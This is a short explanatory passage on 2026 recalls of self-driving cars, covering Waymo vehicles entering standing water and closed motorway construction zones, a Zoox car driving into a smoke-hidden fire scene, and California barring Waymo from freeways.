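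Many recent recalls did not involve predicting other road users. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might let them slow and then "drive into standing water" (NHTSA, 2026). In June, a Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that entered closed motorway construction zones, six times in Phoenix in April and seven times near San Francisco on one day in May. Waymo suspended motorway driving and finished updating 3,871 vehicles by 29 June.

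Regulators can also restrict where the cars may drive. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of the company's cars drove into restricted construction zones near Burlingame. Days later, while still working on the remedy, Waymo filed a recall for cars that enter closed freeway lanes.
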